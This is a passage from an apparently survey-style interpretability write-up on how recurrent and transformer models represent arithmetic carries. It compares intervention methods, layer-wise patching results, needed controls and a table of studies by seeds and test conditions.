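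A null result is more informative if the method works on a network known to carry. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) studies such a network, a small recurrent model that adds four-bit binary numbers starting with the lowest bit. Its only memory of the lower bits is a state of 16 numbers, so that state must contain the information needed for the carry. DAS swapped the carries correctly 99.1% of the time, averaged over five seeds.

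Swapping groups of the original coordinates, without a learned rotation, worked only 77% to 79% of the time. Half the test weight went to pairs whose carry should not change, so an intervention that did nothing would have scored 50%. The network and its carries were the same in both tests, so the lower score is due to a limitation of the method. A carry in a transformer is probably harder to isolate because information can reach the answer by many routes.

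### A carry in a multiplication model

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* has the clearest positive result of these studies. It trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. Putting a space between the digits raised the best accuracy from 1% to 89%. The model predicts each answer digit from the space before it, and its state there represents the incoming carry as an angle on a ring. Carries in this task can be as large as 30, so the model has to distinguish many values.

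The researchers paired products that had a carry of 10 into the thousands with products that had a carry of 5 and the same or nearly the same column sum. They then copied only the state at the space before the thousands digit. When they copied the state after the third of the model's six layers, the digit changed to the predicted value in 46% of cases. This rose to 67% after the fourth layer and 84% after the fifth. Copying the state after any of these layers at any other position had almost no effect.

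This experiment copies a complete state and doesn't train an alignment map, which could learn to connect two unrelated directions. It also varied the size of the carry difference, and the thousands digit shifted by the predicted amount in 95% to 100% of cases, averaged over two seeds.

The 84% figure is for one digit in the best model. When the researchers repeated the test for seven of the eight answer digits in three training runs, the results varied by digit. For the tens digit and the leading digit, the effect was already strong after the second layer in every run. For the ten-thousands digit, copying the state at its own space had no effect through the fourth layer. The effect first appeared at the space before the next higher digit, where copying worked in 36% to 39% of cases. Testing only the expected position would have missed this carry in the middle layers.

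The matched pairs don't show whether the copied state contains the carry or the column's finished total. Suppose a column adds up to 23 before its carry. With a carry of 10 the total is 33, so the digit is 3, and with a carry of 5 the total is 28, so the digit is 8. If copying the state changes the digit from 3 to 8, the state could contain either the carry of 5 or the total of 28.

A different source would distinguish between these explanations. If the source column adds up to 26 and receives a carry of 5, its total is 31. Copying only the carry into the original column should still produce an 8, but copying the total should produce a 1. The paper points out that pairs with different last digits in their column sums would settle the question, but doesn't report such a test.

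The 85% to 95% success rate quoted earlier for matched pairs is weaker evidence than the results from the middle layers. To get that rate, the researchers replaced the state in every layer, including the last. The state after the last layer completely determines the digit, so copying it has to copy the answer.

### Controls for a claim about carries

A swap should change the answer only when it changes the carry. Experimenters should therefore include pairs of sums with the same carry and, for long carry chains, the look-alike sums described earlier.

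If the intervention requires training, researchers should also train it to produce an effect that a carry can't have, such as changing the answer by 7. Success would show that the method is too flexible for changing the answer by 10 to be much evidence about carrying. Researchers should also test random directions or components of the same size, because a large enough disturbance can change digits for reasons unrelated to carrying.

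Experimenters should test components in groups as well as one at a time, because testing a single head can miss its role when another head duplicates it, as happened in the small addition models. Repeating the test on models trained with different seeds shows whether the finding depends on one training run. Retraining a large language model is usually impractical, but researchers can repeat the search for the carry variable from different random starts and on other models.

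The studies differ most in their use of seeds, and very few repeat an intervention at unseen lengths:

| Study | Random or other comparison | Group test | Seeds | Unseen lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quirke and colleagues, small addition models | Random sets of nodes | Yes | One per model | No |
| Mueller and colleagues, carry benchmark | Random subspaces, added by Muratore and Mathis | No | One | No |
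| Dalton, Olmo-3-7B | Random directions | Eight tokens together | One model, two versions | No |
| *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* | Other token positions | All layers together | Three | No |
| Chang and colleagues, recurrent network | Several alignment methods | Several sites together | Five | No |

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing interventions at unseen lengths when they patched a fine-tuned model on carry chains longer than those in its training data. But the model was already failing on those chains, so the test could not show how a successful model carries beyond its training range.

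A better model to test would be one that still adds correctly at several times its training length. The experimenter would find the carry state on sums within the training range, then swap it in exactly the same way on longer operands and longer carry chains. The swap has to happen before the model has settled the digit, because tests on the late loops of looped models can miss how they reached an answer. If the swap still changed the expected digit, the model would probably be using the same carry mechanism at the new length. If the swap stopped working but the model still added correctly without it, the model might have switched to another mechanism, or the same mechanism might have moved to a different part of the model's state.
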